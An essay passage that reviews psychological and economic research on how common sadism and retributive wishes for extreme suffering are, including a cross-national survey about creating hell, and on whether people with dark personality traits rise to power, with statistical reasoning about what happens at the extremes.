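In the survey, 16.7% of respondents agreed with the item about hell, which implies a true rate of 15.7%, so random answers hardly matter here. But if the true rate were 1%, nearly 2.6% would agree, more than 60% of them by accident. If it were 0.1%, 1.7% would agree, about 94% of them by accident. A larger sample would not help, because the number of careless respondents would grow in proportion.

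Asking several questions helps limit the effect of random answers. Someone who answers at random has a 40% chance of agreeing with one cruel statement but only about a 1% chance of agreeing with five in a row. Random answering can also explain almost none of the 3% who averaged 4 or more on the website, because random answers to 16 items nearly always average close to 3.

People who answer as a joke are a harder problem, since they can choose the most shocking answer every time. If the 4% all ticked "strongly agree" on the item about hell, excluding them would lower strong agreement from 6.4% to 2.5%, and total agreement to 13.2%. The more extreme the attitude, the more a few jokers can distort the result, and a longer questionnaire will not help identify them if they answer consistently.

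People who conceal their cruelty, by contrast, push the estimates down. Many people have reason to hide their cruelty, even from themselves, and few gain anything by pretending to be cruel. Those with the most to hide may also be the best at hiding it, which is especially worrying when a test decides who gets a job. Asking people who know them may not help much. Uzieblo and colleagues (2022) studied 259 heterosexual couples and found that the women tended to underrate how psychopathic their partners were. The women's ratings of how manipulative the men were correlated at only 0.32 with the men's ratings of themselves.

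Self-selection could push the estimates either way. People who visit a website to measure their dark traits may have unusually strong ones or be proud of them, or they may be unusually honest and reflective. The site asks visitors at the end whether they want their answers deleted, so people who were only trying it out can keep their answers out of the data, but this relies on goodwill, which malevolent visitors are the least likely to have.

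People probably hide a common attitude like wanting revenge more often than they falsely claim it as a joke, so the true rate may well be higher than the surveys suggest. When only one person in a hundred or a thousand reports an attitude, jokes and careless answers could easily account for the whole result.

### What people do when spite costs money

Economists avoid some of these problems by giving people real money and letting them destroy someone else's. When doing so costs people part of their own earnings, they have less reason to do it as a joke.

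Zizzo and Oswald (2001) call this destruction "burning" in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* An article in Reason (2002) describes the set-up. Participants in groups of four received nearly equal sums and then played a gambling game on computers. Two of the four also received extra cash, and everyone in the group knew it. Participants could then pay to burn the others' money. The highest price was 25 pence for each pound destroyed, according to Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*.

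According to a summary in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021), about two thirds of participants burned some money. Most still did so at 25 pence. The economists had expected little burning, especially at the highest price. The price elasticity was mostly below one, meaning that a 10% increase in price reduced burning by less than 10%, so people generally spent more in total on burning as it became more expensive.

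This does not mean that two thirds of people are spiteful in general, because the extra cash had created an obvious unfairness. Zizzo and Oswald found that many burners, especially the disadvantaged ones, cared whether the others deserved their money. Disadvantaged players mainly burned the money of those who had received a windfall. The players who had gained most burned the money of rich and poor alike, which is harder to explain by a sense of fairness. They may have expected the others to burn their money and wanted to retaliate in advance.

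In Abbink and Sadrieh's (2009) "joy-of-destruction" game, two players receive the same amount of money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. Neither gains anything by destroying it. When the victim could tell what had happened, players destroyed money in fewer than 10% of decisions. The rate rose to almost 40% in a version where chance could also destroy some of the money, so the victim could not know whom to blame. This suggests that many people hold back from petty cruelty only when somebody could find out, and a dictator has less reason to fear being found out.

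*An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* used a simpler version of the experiment and found a lower rate. Each of 172 people decided once whether to pay to destroy an anonymous partner's money, and 18 of them (10.46%) did. The experimenters had first put some participants in a good mood and others in a bad one, but the rates did not differ significantly between these groups. Participants expected about 23% of partners to be destructive, more than twice the real rate, so some of the 18 may have been retaliating for something they wrongly believed their partner was about to do. Destroying the partner's money could not protect their own, because both players chose at the same time.

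Scarcity also seems to make people more destructive. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a review, reports higher rates of destruction in Namibia than in Ukraine, and higher rates in drier parts of Namibia than in wetter ones. The comparison within Namibia is useful evidence about causes because people's personalities don't affect rainfall, although dry and wet regions may differ in other ways.

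Some people also pay to punish those who have been generous. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the results of the same game played in 16 cities. Four players each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gained but the contributor lost. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could spend one token to take three from another player.

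In some cities, players punished people who had contributed more than them as heavily as they punished freeloaders. This "antisocial punishment" was rare in other cities, and it was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. Revenge is one likely explanation, since freeloaders who lost tokens may have guessed that a generous player took them. Other players may have disliked people who made them look bad.

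Willingness to pay to harm strangers was fairly common in these experiments, with rates from about a tenth to two thirds depending on the rules. But these rates are a poor estimate of how many people want others to suffer, since two thirds of people would surely not pay to have a stranger tortured. The victims lost a few pounds, and participants may have wanted only to see them lose. Participants may also have burned money because the experimenters had given them a way to do it and little else to do.

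### Differences between countries

If conditions such as scarcity and weak laws make people crueller, the share of dangerous people can change. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025) compared the D scores of 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and 144,576 people in the 50 US states. It combined data on corruption, inequality, poverty and violence into a single index for each place. According to *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025), these data came from about 20 years before the personality tests, so that they would reflect the conditions in which many respondents grew up.

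People in places with worse conditions, such as more corruption and inequality, scored higher on dark personality traits. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* reports, for example, that scores were higher in Indonesia and Mexico than in Denmark and New Zealand, and higher in Louisiana and Nevada than in Utah and Vermont. The effects were small, and scores varied far more within societies than between them.

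The title of the paper overstates the result, because a correlation between conditions and personality does not show that the conditions explain personality. Selfish people may make a country corrupt, or a third factor may cause both. Measuring the conditions 20 years earlier only partly deals with this, since corrupt countries tend to stay corrupt. Respondents also chose to take the test online, and the researchers did not know how long each respondent had lived in their current location.

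Random answers could produce a similar pattern. People who answer at random average about 3, the middle of the scale, and every national average is below that, so a country with more careless respondents will seem darker than it is. If sincere respondents in two countries both average 2.2, but 5% of respondents answer at random in one and 15% in the other, the national averages will be 2.24 and 2.32. Questions can also mean different things in different places. Someone who sees beggars and street violence every day may find it less hard "to see someone suffering" because he is used to it.

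In a second study with similar results, people in more democratic countries scored lower on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy (Dolan, 2025, *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows*). Here too, democracy might improve people's characters, or people with better characters might be more likely to build and keep a democracy.

If social conditions do affect D, even a small effect could matter at the extremes. Suppose D follows a bell curve and bad conditions raise everybody's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Hardly anyone would notice the change in an average person, but the number of people more than three standard deviations above the old average would rise by about 38%, from 135 to 187 in every 100,000. Nobody knows whether the real distribution has this shape so far from the average, so the calculation could be wrong by a lot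 in either direction.

### How many people would want extreme suffering

The first premise of the argument requires only that a few people would want others to suffer terribly for a very long time, if that were possible. Nobody knows how many such people there are. The evidence comes from one-line survey items that don't specify how severe the suffering would be, and from experiments in which the harms are small. Estimating from this evidence how many people would want extreme suffering requires guessing how many of those who would take one punch so that an enemy gets two would also choose a thousand for the enemy, and how many would still want this after the enemy begged them to stop.

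Most of them probably would not. People often have violent fantasies that they would be horrified to see carried out, and anger usually fades. The true share could be one in a hundred or one in a million, and ordinary surveys could not distinguish these, because random answers alone would produce more agreement than either. People may not know whether they themselves would, since hardly anyone has had the power to find out.

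Even if only one person in 100,000 had these traits, there would be about 80,000 such people in a world of eight billion. A ruler chosen at random would still have only a one in 100,000 chance of being one of them, so the danger would depend mainly on whether such people are unusually likely to gain power, or whether having power leads more people to develop these traits.

Researchers could narrow the range by specifying how severe the suffering would be and how long it would last, asking about it in several different ways, and asking the same people again months later to see whether they still wanted it. Surveys about eternal punishment already specify the duration, but their answers also depend on what people believe about God.

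## People who want extreme suffering as a punishment

People with no dark traits can still want someone to suffer because they think that person deserves it. Retributivism is the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. According to research cited in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, most people's feelings about punishment are at least partly retributive. The essay quotes the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for his compassionate approach to human behaviour, who has fantasised about keeping Hitler alive but paralysed, blind and deaf, with a cancer that made every moment feel like an eternity in hell. Sapolsky is adamant he would never want to act on this.

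### Reasons for punishing

Suppose a man sets fire to a house and a child dies. A judge who cares only about deterrence would be content with a fake punishment, as long as everyone believed it was real. A judge who believes in proportionate retribution wants the man to suffer even if it deters nobody, but only as much as his crime warrants. If she thinks it warrants twenty years in prison, she will regard a twenty-first year as an injustice.

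The child's father wants vengeance. He may want the arsonist to suffer far more than either judge would want, but he has no particular wish to hurt arsonists in other countries. A fourth person believes that the arsonist, and everyone like him, deserves unbearable pain forever. No amount of suffering would be enough for this person, so his view is the most dangerous if he gains the power to act on it.

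The philosopher Michael S. Moore tries to isolate retribution with a thought experiment. A rapist has an accident that leaves him harmless, and the state could pretend to punish him without anyone finding out. Moore expects most people to want him really punished anyway. *Does suffering suffice?* (Bauer and Poama, 2020) tested a version of this on 881 people. In this version, the rapist received ten years in prison, although he was no longer dangerous and his sentence would not deter anyone. Participants read that he was either very happy or very unhappy there. The researchers also varied whether he apologised to his victim and offered to work for an organisation that helps abused women.

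Participants then rated how far justice had been done, from 0 to 10. Making the prisoner very unhappy instead of very happy raised the average rating by about 0.56 points, while the apology and the offer of work raised it by 1.17. People therefore cared somewhat about whether he suffered, but more about whether he tried to make amends. However, the text about amends was longer and may have attracted more attention.

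How many of these people were retributivists depends heavily on the question, so a single percentage for how many people want wrongdoers to suffer can be misleading. When Bauer and Poama asked participants to describe the most important aim of punishment in their own words, 12% mentioned suffering. When participants were given a list of aims, 24% put giving offenders what they deserve first. But when asked whether criminals deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits, 70% answered above the midpoint of the scale.

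### Punishing someone who will never know

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) studied what 111 men in Zurich did when they had to pay to punish someone. In each round, a participant and a bystander could entrust five Swiss francs each to a third player, the trustee. The money multiplied, and the trustee returned half, a quarter or none of it. The participant then received another five francs and could spend any of it on punishment. Each franc spent took two from the trustee.

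In half of the rounds, the trustee would receive a message about any punishment. In the other half, he would never find out, and he could not work it out from his final payment because he did not know how much money he had started with. He could not learn anything from hidden punishment, so someone who only wanted to deter selfishness would not pay for it.

Participants still paid for hidden punishment, and they spent more on punishing trustees who had returned nothing than on punishing those who had been fair, a fairly large difference (0.74 standard deviations). They spent less when a computer had chosen the amount returned, so envy or a general wish to make others poorer cannot fully explain the result. Participants also punished trustees who had cheated the bystander, but less heavily than those who had cheated the participants themselves.

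Participants punished more often and more heavily when the punishment was open than when it was hidden. This may be because they also wanted to teach the trustee a lesson, though Crockett and colleagues note that some may have wanted to upset him. If so, measuring the desire for retribution by hidden punishment alone underestimates it.

These men paid to make a cheating trustee worse off, as an end in itself, which is a weaker desire than wanting him to suffer. A trustee who never learns of the punishment goes home with a few francs less and feels no pain about it, so the participants' motive may have been closer to wanting to defeat him than to make him miserable.

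Two other studies suggest that the consequences of punishment matter a good deal to people. In *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, children spent an average of 4.55 coins in a control condition, 5.10 on hidden punishment and more than 6 when punishment could prevent future wrongs. Prevention thus increased spending about twice as much as retribution did. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* argues that pure retributivists should find punishment equally satisfying whatever its effect on the wrongdoer, and cites earlier findings that people's satisfaction does depend on that effect. But people who want the wrongdoer to hurt would also care about the effect on him.

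People also seem to be poor judges of this motive in themselves. In the Zurich experiment, participants rated retribution only 1.75 out of 5 on average as a reason for their choices, compared with 3.06 for deterrence. Their ratings for deterrence correlated at 0.42 with how much they paid for it, but for retribution the correlation was 0.02. They may have been ashamed of wanting revenge, or unaware that they wanted it.

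### A survey about eternal punishment

Althaus and his co-authors asked directly about extreme suffering in a survey for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They recruited 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

- If hell did not exist, or stopped existing, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
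- The participant would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
- The world should have such a system.

Participants who agreed were counted only if they also gave two other answers. They had to choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, from options that started at "not at all" and included minutes, hours and millions of years. They also had to say that at least 1% of all people, or about 80 million, deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers called those who gave all three answers "consistent and concerning".

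| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create the system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have the system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

These rates are for the 1,084 participants who remained after the researchers removed almost two thirds of the sample. Participants had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. The researchers also asked, on different pages, what percentage of people deserve extremely happy lives and what percentage deserve unbearable pain forever, and they excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%. A stricter filter left 748 people, who were somewhat less retributive but gave similar results.

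Random answers cannot explain rates this high. Someone clicking at random would agree with the statement about hell three times in seven and choose "forever", the last of 11 options, once in 11. Even if they always put the share of deserving people at 1% or more, they would give all three answers only about 4% of the time. Someone who chose the maximum for every answer would give all three, but the 110% rule would exclude them.

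The differences between countries are less reliable. The British and American rates come from one recruitment website and the others from another, and the two may attract different people. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants passed the filters, and even their answers were inconsistent. About 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% gave all three answers. Still, most people in China are atheists or agnostics, so its place in the higher group suggests that people can want eternal punishment without believing in a God who inflicts it.

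Some participants may also have reached the 1% threshold while thinking of far fewer people. Someone thinking of a few thousand murderers and torturers would have needed to enter a tiny fraction of 1%, and people are bad at judging such small shares. But a quarter of the participants said that at least 7% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and it is unlikely that they all had so few people in mind.

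### Whether anyone would act on such answers

Most of these people would probably not build a hell if they could. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that participants in a hurry might have read the question as asking whether they approve of evil people, and answered to show strong disapproval. Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent and would prefer that nobody end up there. Participants also didn't have to look at a victim, or think about what the millionth year of unbearable pain would be like for someone who had stolen, killed or left the faith.

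Religion restrains many believers too. Christianity and Islam both teach that God alone judges the dead, so most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous. According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed one. Its concern is that some believers could misread scripture. Some have tried to make prophecies come true, as when ISIS spent resources on holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value where a prophecy placed the final battle. A believer of this kind might decide that scripture requires a hell and that he has a duty to create it.

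Acting on a cruel opinion normally takes effort and a tolerance for watching people suffer. An obedient AI could remove both obstacles. If a ruler only had to say what he wanted, giving an order would be about as easy as answering a survey, and he would never need to see the result. The essay compares this with the crew of the *Enola Gay*, who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima but probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand.

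The survey's rates therefore seem a reasonable rough upper limit on how many people would choose eternal torment for others after a little thought. The true share could be much lower. Researchers could learn more by describing one particular victim and asking participants to justify the punishment.

### Ideological fanaticism

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines ideological fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty in one's beliefs, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Each trait is a matter of degree, and the most dangerous people have all three. Strong convictions alone do not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King, for example, held views that were radical for his time, but he remained open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

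Most people want to punish only a small number of serious wrongdoers, and do not want their suffering to be extreme or permanent. Fanaticism can remove both of these limits on ordinary retributivism. For example, a woman who believes that child murderers deserve to suffer might come to believe that all members of some minority are complicit in murdering children. She would then want the whole minority to suffer, though her character may not have changed and she may still be kind to everyone she considers innocent.

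Groups can make this worse, because members may compete to prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher punishments, until anyone who suggests only execution looks like a traitor. Fanatical movements also tend to treat mercy as weakness. In 1918 the Bolshevik newspaper *Krasnaya Gazeta* promised that "we will make our hearts cruel, hard, and immovable". Many followers of such movements are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, while others go along out of fear or to advance their careers.

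The essay estimates that between 500 million and one billion people, or roughly 6–12% of humanity, are fanatics. It bases this mainly on surveys about support for ideological violence, many of them 10 to 20 years old, and says that the total depends heavily on how strictly one defines fanaticism. The estimate also doesn't measure how many people want eternal torment for others. For example, someone who wants the death penalty for people who leave Islam wants a punishment that would end their suffering on earth.

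### Fanatics and sadists compared

There are several reasons to think fanaticism is the larger danger. Fanatics can attract millions of followers, and many will die for their cause, whereas people with strong dark traits are usually too selfish for that. Fanaticism also contributed to most of the deadliest atrocities since 1800. Fanatics may also want more people to suffer. A sadist might be satisfied with a thousand victims, but someone who believes that every sinner must suffer will want to punish all of them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that malevolent people are probably easier to bargain with, since fanatics often see compromise as betrayal.

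However, fanatical movements need leaders, and the essay accepts that these leaders almost always have strong dark traits. Narcissists may invent ideologies, and sadists may adopt one because it permits cruelty. The goals of many ideologies would also be met if their enemies were dead, exiled or converted, but a sadist needs living victims and doesn't need them to be guilty of anything. Finally, a fanatic's hatred depends on beliefs that could turn out to be false, even if he refuses to give them up, whereas a sadist's cruelty doesn't depend on such beliefs.

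The survey suggests that both sadism and fanaticism matter. The wish to create hell correlated at 0.25 with sadism, which was measured with a questionnaire chosen because none of its items mention people deserving to suffer. The wish also correlated at 0.26 to 0.37 with several items about fanaticism, such as the belief that some texts or traditions are always correct and that nobody should doubt them. None of these correlations is strong, and the differences between them are too small to show which disposition matters more.

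Some readers of the essay rejected its emphasis on ideology. One commenter pointed out that the Mongols did not consider their enemies evil and conquered them simply to build an empire, so ending fanaticism would stop the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. In his view, atrocities committed in the name of an ideology would often have harmed just as many people without it. He blamed imbalances of power, which also made Western colonialism possible, and wanted to spread power out so that potential victims could fight back.

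A co-author replied that a pure conqueror has no reason to inflict eternal suffering and would be open to bargaining. He also argued that wars are more likely between equals, and that the years of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 were unusually peaceful. The commenter answered that a benevolent power may not stay benevolent, so an imbalance of power is dangerous whatever the stronger side wants today.

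The commenter makes a good case about conquest and mass killing, but the reply is right about extreme suffering as an end in itself, because a conqueror gains nothing by keeping his victims in pain once he has their land. The commenter's point about power still holds, since neither a fanatic nor a sadist could torment millions of people who were able to resist.

### A wider first premise

Retributivists want suffering as an end in itself, so they satisfy the first premise of the argument from malevolence without being cruel in the ordinary sense. They appear to far outnumber sadists. Most want only limited suffering for a few people, so they are currently a minor danger. But some already say they want unlimited suffering for millions, and fanaticism could lead others to want the same.

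A remedy aimed only at personality would miss many of these people. Suppose that sadism and the wish to create hell both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.25, as in the survey. A perfect test that kept the most sadistic 15% of people out of power would exclude only about a quarter of the 15% who most want to create hell. The rest of that group might be conscientious, self-sacrificing and popular with their colleagues.

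Asking candidates about their views on punishment would not solve the problem either. The men in Zurich could not or would not report their own retributive motives, even with nothing at stake, and a candidate for high office would have much more reason to hide his. He could also become a fanatic after taking office. It would be safer to limit what any ruler can do to people, whatever he believes they deserve. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests extending today's human rights law to outlaw the worst acts under whatever system governs the world after advanced AI. Such a ban would apply to both sadists and sincere believers, but somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce it.

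## Whether people with dark traits reach positions of power

A sadist without power can torment his family or a few prisoners, but he does not threaten the long-term future. Althaus and Baumann write that malevolent people often rise to power, and name ten dictators, including Hitler and Pol Pot, as the clearest examples. The list is good evidence that such people can come to rule a country, but it does not show that malevolence helped them, because it leaves out malevolent people who sought power and failed, and rulers who were not malevolent.

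People with dark traits may want power more than others do, get it more often, or keep it longer. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a vain and quarrelsome person may want to be president but fail to win the support of his local party committee. The traits also need separate treatment, because we can infer almost nothing about sadists from a finding that narcissists do well in job interviews.

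### Wanting power

A 2019 study by Houston, cited in *What is malevolence?*, found that all four dark tetrad traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, correlate with wanting power. The reasons probably differ by trait. Narcissists want to be admired and to feel superior, and research by O'Reilly and Pfeffer suggests that they are more willing than others to engage in office politics and think they are better at it. Machiavellian people tend to want wealth, fame and a good image, which are easier to get with power.

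Early studies also linked sadism to a desire for dominance and status, but this may only be because many sadists are narcissistic or psychopathic too. Sadism could even draw people away from high office, since a prison guard has access to victims without first spending decades in politics. A president can cause far more suffering but sees very little of it, and nobody knows how much sadists want suffering that they cannot observe.

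Insecurity may also lead people with dark traits to seek power. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* reports three experiments, with 141, 238 and 602 participants, on the tetrad traits other than sadism. People who scored high on these traits became more hostile when they felt uncertain about themselves, and this hostility made them more eager to lead.

Motivation can change who holds power even if voters and employers are indifferent to character. If 1% of ordinary people sought high office, compared with 3% of narcissists, narcissists would be about three times as common among candidates as in the population. The same would be true among winners if candidates from both groups were equally likely to win.

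The best evidence of this kind about politicians comes from Germany, where Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for state parliaments a six-item questionnaire measuring D, the core that dark traits share. According to *What is malevolence?*, the candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a scale from 1 to 5, a large difference. Politicians have more reason than students to give flattering answers, so the real gap could be larger. But students are a poor substitute for the general public, and the questionnaire was short. Some of the candidates also presumably lost, so the result is mainly about who seeks office.

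### Narcissists and first impressions

Narcissists seem to get power slightly more often than other people. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined earlier studies and separated two outcomes that researchers had often mixed up. "Leadership emergence" means that other people see someone as a leader, usually without knowing much about how well that person performs. "Leadership effectiveness" is how well someone leads a group towards its goals. Narcissism was positively related to emergence but not to effectiveness, at least when supervisors, colleagues or subordinates did the rating, although narcissists thought they were very good leaders.

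Experiments with strangers show how narcissists can reach positions of power. In one that Grijalva and colleagues describe, managers held a group discussion without an appointed leader, and even independent experts with at least 20 hours of training in rating people saw the narcissists as leaders. In another, by Paulhus (1998), groups met over several weeks. After the first meeting, participants described the narcissists as confident, entertaining and attractive, but by the end they described them as hostile, arrogant and cold.

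Grijalva and colleagues also found that extraversion (being sociable, assertive and energetic) could explain narcissists' whole advantage, so an equally extraverted person with no narcissism should do just as well. But if extraverts tend to rise and narcissists tend to be extraverts, narcissists will still be overrepresented in positions of power, whether or not narcissism itself helped them get there.

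*What is malevolence?* cites a longitudinal study of 1,526 people that found a weak positive relationship between narcissism and supervising other people at work. However, the participants reported on themselves, and narcissists may exaggerate their responsibilities.

Narcissists who become leaders are more likely to be bad ones. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership, based on 24 estimates and 5,498 people. This is much stronger than any known relationship between a dark trait and becoming a leader.

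### Psychopaths in companies

Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, studied 203 people whom seven US companies had chosen for management training. Most were already managers, from supervisors to company presidents, and 45 were salespeople, key staff or other professionals with no subordinates. Babiak, who consulted for the companies, interviewed all of them, observed them at work, spoke to their colleagues and scored them on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised.

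Eight of the 203 participants (3.9%) scored at least 30 out of 40, the usual cut-off for psychopathy. The researchers converted the scores to those of a shorter checklist to compare them with a large sample of the general public. On that checklist, 5.9% of the corporate sample reached a threshold for possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of the public. But the corporate sample's average score was slightly lower than the public's, and 80% of the participants scored between 0 and 3 on the original 40-point scale.

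Because the estimate rests on eight people, sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 2% to 8%. Babiak also did all the ratings himself, so we can't tell whether another rater would have agreed with him. Companies that let in a consultant known for his interest in problem employees may have had more such employees than most companies.

Psychopathy had almost no correlation with rank (*r* = 0.02), but this compares only people whom the companies had already selected. If psychopathic traits help people become managers but do not help them after that, a comparison among managers will not show the effect. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, two were vice-presidents and two were directors.

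Higher psychopathy scores correlated with better company ratings for communication (0.33) and strategic thinking (0.30), but with much worse ratings for being a team player (−0.71) and poorer performance appraisals from bosses (−0.41). People with high scores may have advanced anyway because the companies were charmed into overlooking their poor results, or simply because the companies were slow to act on them.

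The 12.9% rate that Sanz-García and colleagues calculated for people in organisations is even less informative about powerful people. It combines Babiak's participants with two Australian samples: 261 purchasing and supply professionals, and 204 advertising agency workers, almost half of whom had low-level jobs. The confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. Both Australian studies used questionnaires with statistical cut-offs, and they must account for most of the 12.9%, since Babiak's figure was 3.9%.

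Surveys of occupations have a similar problem. Sanz-García and colleagues describe an online survey of 5,400 people by Dutton, in which the ten professions with the most psychopathic traits in the United Kingdom included company chief executives and lawyers, but also chefs, priests and civil servants. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, an internet survey of 3,388 people, found that managers had more psychopathic traits than people in other jobs. The associations in this survey were mostly small, and at most medium-sized.

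*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 92 studies from this research. In an article for SPSP, Landay and Harms write that people with psychopathic tendencies are slightly more likely to become business leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

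The results differed by sex. Psychopathic tendencies made men more likely to become leaders, while women who had them received worse ratings as leaders. Nearly all the people who have held extreme power have been men, so the advantage for men matters most here, and an average over both sexes may understate it.

The psychopathic traits that help people to lead are probably not the ones associated with enjoying cruelty. Smith (2013), in *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace*, divided psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition (poor self-control), and found that only boldness was associated with leadership activity. Sadism is associated far more with meanness than with boldness. A high rate of psychopathy among executives would therefore be weak evidence of a high rate of sadism.

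### Disagreeable people fourteen years later

Most of these studies measured personality in people who already had power, so they cannot distinguish traits that helped people gain power from traits they developed after gaining it. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps et al., 2020) avoided this problem by using personality tests that participants had taken as students at American universities, then contacting them about 14 years later to find out how much power they had at work.

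In the first study, of 457 people, extraversion predicted power (standardised coefficient 0.25). Disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, callous and selfish, did not (0.045, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). In the second study, of 214 people, the coefficients were 0.24 for extraversion and 0.02 for disagreeableness. Colleagues in the second study also rated the participants' power, and their ratings largely agreed with the participants' own accounts. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones, and disagreeable people had no clear advantage in companies with a harsh, combative culture.

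The second study suggests why. Colleagues rated how much each participant intimidated people, built alliances with influential people, cared about others and did good work. All four behaviours correlated with having more power, intimidation most weakly (0.21) and building alliances most strongly (0.49). Disagreeable people intimidated others more but were less generous and helpful, and the effects on their power roughly cancelled out.

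This is the strongest evidence that nastiness gives people no advantage in an ordinary career, but it doesn't show that organisations keep nasty people out. As Anderson and colleagues point out, disagreeable people reached powerful positions at about the same rate as agreeable ones. If the same were true of sadists, they would be as common among the powerful as in the general population.

The result is about disagreeable people, who are not necessarily sadists or even Machiavellians. A Machiavellian may be charming when it is useful. The participants had attended good universities and were mostly between 28 and 44 at follow-up, so few can have been near the height of their careers. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics, although he thought disagreeable politicians might also have trouble keeping the alliances they need.

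### Politicians, and keeping power

Heads of government rarely complete personality questionnaires, so psychologists usually ask experts to rate politicians from a distance. Nai and Toros (2020) compared such ratings for politicians around the world and found that autocrats scored higher than non-autocrats on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In other research cited in *What is malevolence?*, experts rated American presidents as more narcissistic than the general population, and presidents with more grandiose narcissism tended to have greater reputations.

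These ratings are partly circular. An expert who knows that a man has jailed journalists will rate him as callous, even if he was gentle before he took office. The comparison between autocrats and other politicians also doesn't show whether dark traits helped anyone win, because all of them already had political careers.

To avoid relying on reputation, Ten Brinke and colleagues (2016) studied the nonverbal behaviour of 151 United States senators in their speeches. Senators whose behaviour suggested virtues such as courage and wisdom became more influential after they took on leadership roles. Those whose behaviour suggested vices, particularly psychopathy, gained no influence or even lost some. Facial expressions and gestures are a doubtful guide to character, but the result fits Paulhus's finding that members of discussion groups gradually turned against the narcissists among them.

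There is not much other evidence about keeping power, and Anderson and colleagues explicitly leave the question open. *What is malevolence?* cites several studies linking dark traits to success in business and politics, and notes that grandiose narcissists tend to have good psychological well-being, which might help them keep power. But a successful career is not quite the same as staying in office, because someone can succeed by changing jobs every few years, before their colleagues find them out.

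Differences in how long malevolent and other rulers stay in power could matter as much as differences in how often they gain it. Suppose 5% of new rulers are malevolent and last 20 years on average, while the others last five. About 17% of the rulers in office at any given time would then be malevolent. If rulers could make themselves impossible to remove, one malevolent ruler who did so would hold power permanently, however long the other rulers had lasted.

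### What a small correlation does at the top

A correlation too small for anyone to notice in an office can make a large difference among the most powerful people in the world. To see this, suppose that a dark trait and power both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from the average, and that their correlation is *r*. For someone whose power is *P* standard deviations above average, the trait then has an expected value of

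*rP*,

with almost as much variation around it as in the general population when *r* is small.

About 2.3% of people score more than two standard deviations above average on the trait. If the correlation between the trait and power (*r*) is 0.07, which would fit a description like "slightly more likely to become leaders", the share rises to only 3.0% among the most powerful tenth of the population. A researcher would need a very large sample to detect this difference. But the most powerful one in a million, about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, average almost five standard deviations above the mean in power. They therefore average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean on the trait, and about 5% of them score more than two standard deviations above it.

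The effect is greater for more extreme people. Most people two standard deviations above average would presumably never want to torture anyone. The last column shows the chances under the same assumptions if the dangerous people are instead the highest one in 100,000 on some trait.

| Correlation between trait and power | Share of the top one in a million who are two standard deviations above average | Chance that one of them is among the highest 1 in 100,000 on the trait |
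|---|---|---|
| −0.07 | 1% | 1 in 530,000 |
| 0 | 2.3% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.07 | 5% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 1 in 2,400 |

A correlation of −0.07 would make such people rarer among the powerful, so even the direction of a tiny correlation matters. The existing studies are not precise enough to establish that direction. The confidence interval in the first study by Anderson and colleagues ran from −0.04 to 0.14. Treated as correlations, these values would mean that between about 1% and 9% of the most powerful one in a million people are more than two standard deviations above average in disagreeableness. A result that looks like no effect is therefore compatible with such people being about four times as common at the top as in the general population.

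### Why the top may be different

The calculation assumes that whatever helps people become managers helps them equally to become presidents and dictators. Almost nothing is known about whether this is true, and it can't be inferred from a correlation measured in offices. In a hypothetical country of ten million people, character might make no difference to anyone's career, except that the ten most powerful people are all two standard deviations above average in sadism. Sadists would then be running the country, but those ten people would raise the correlation between sadism and power across the whole population by only about 0.00001, which is too little for any survey to detect.

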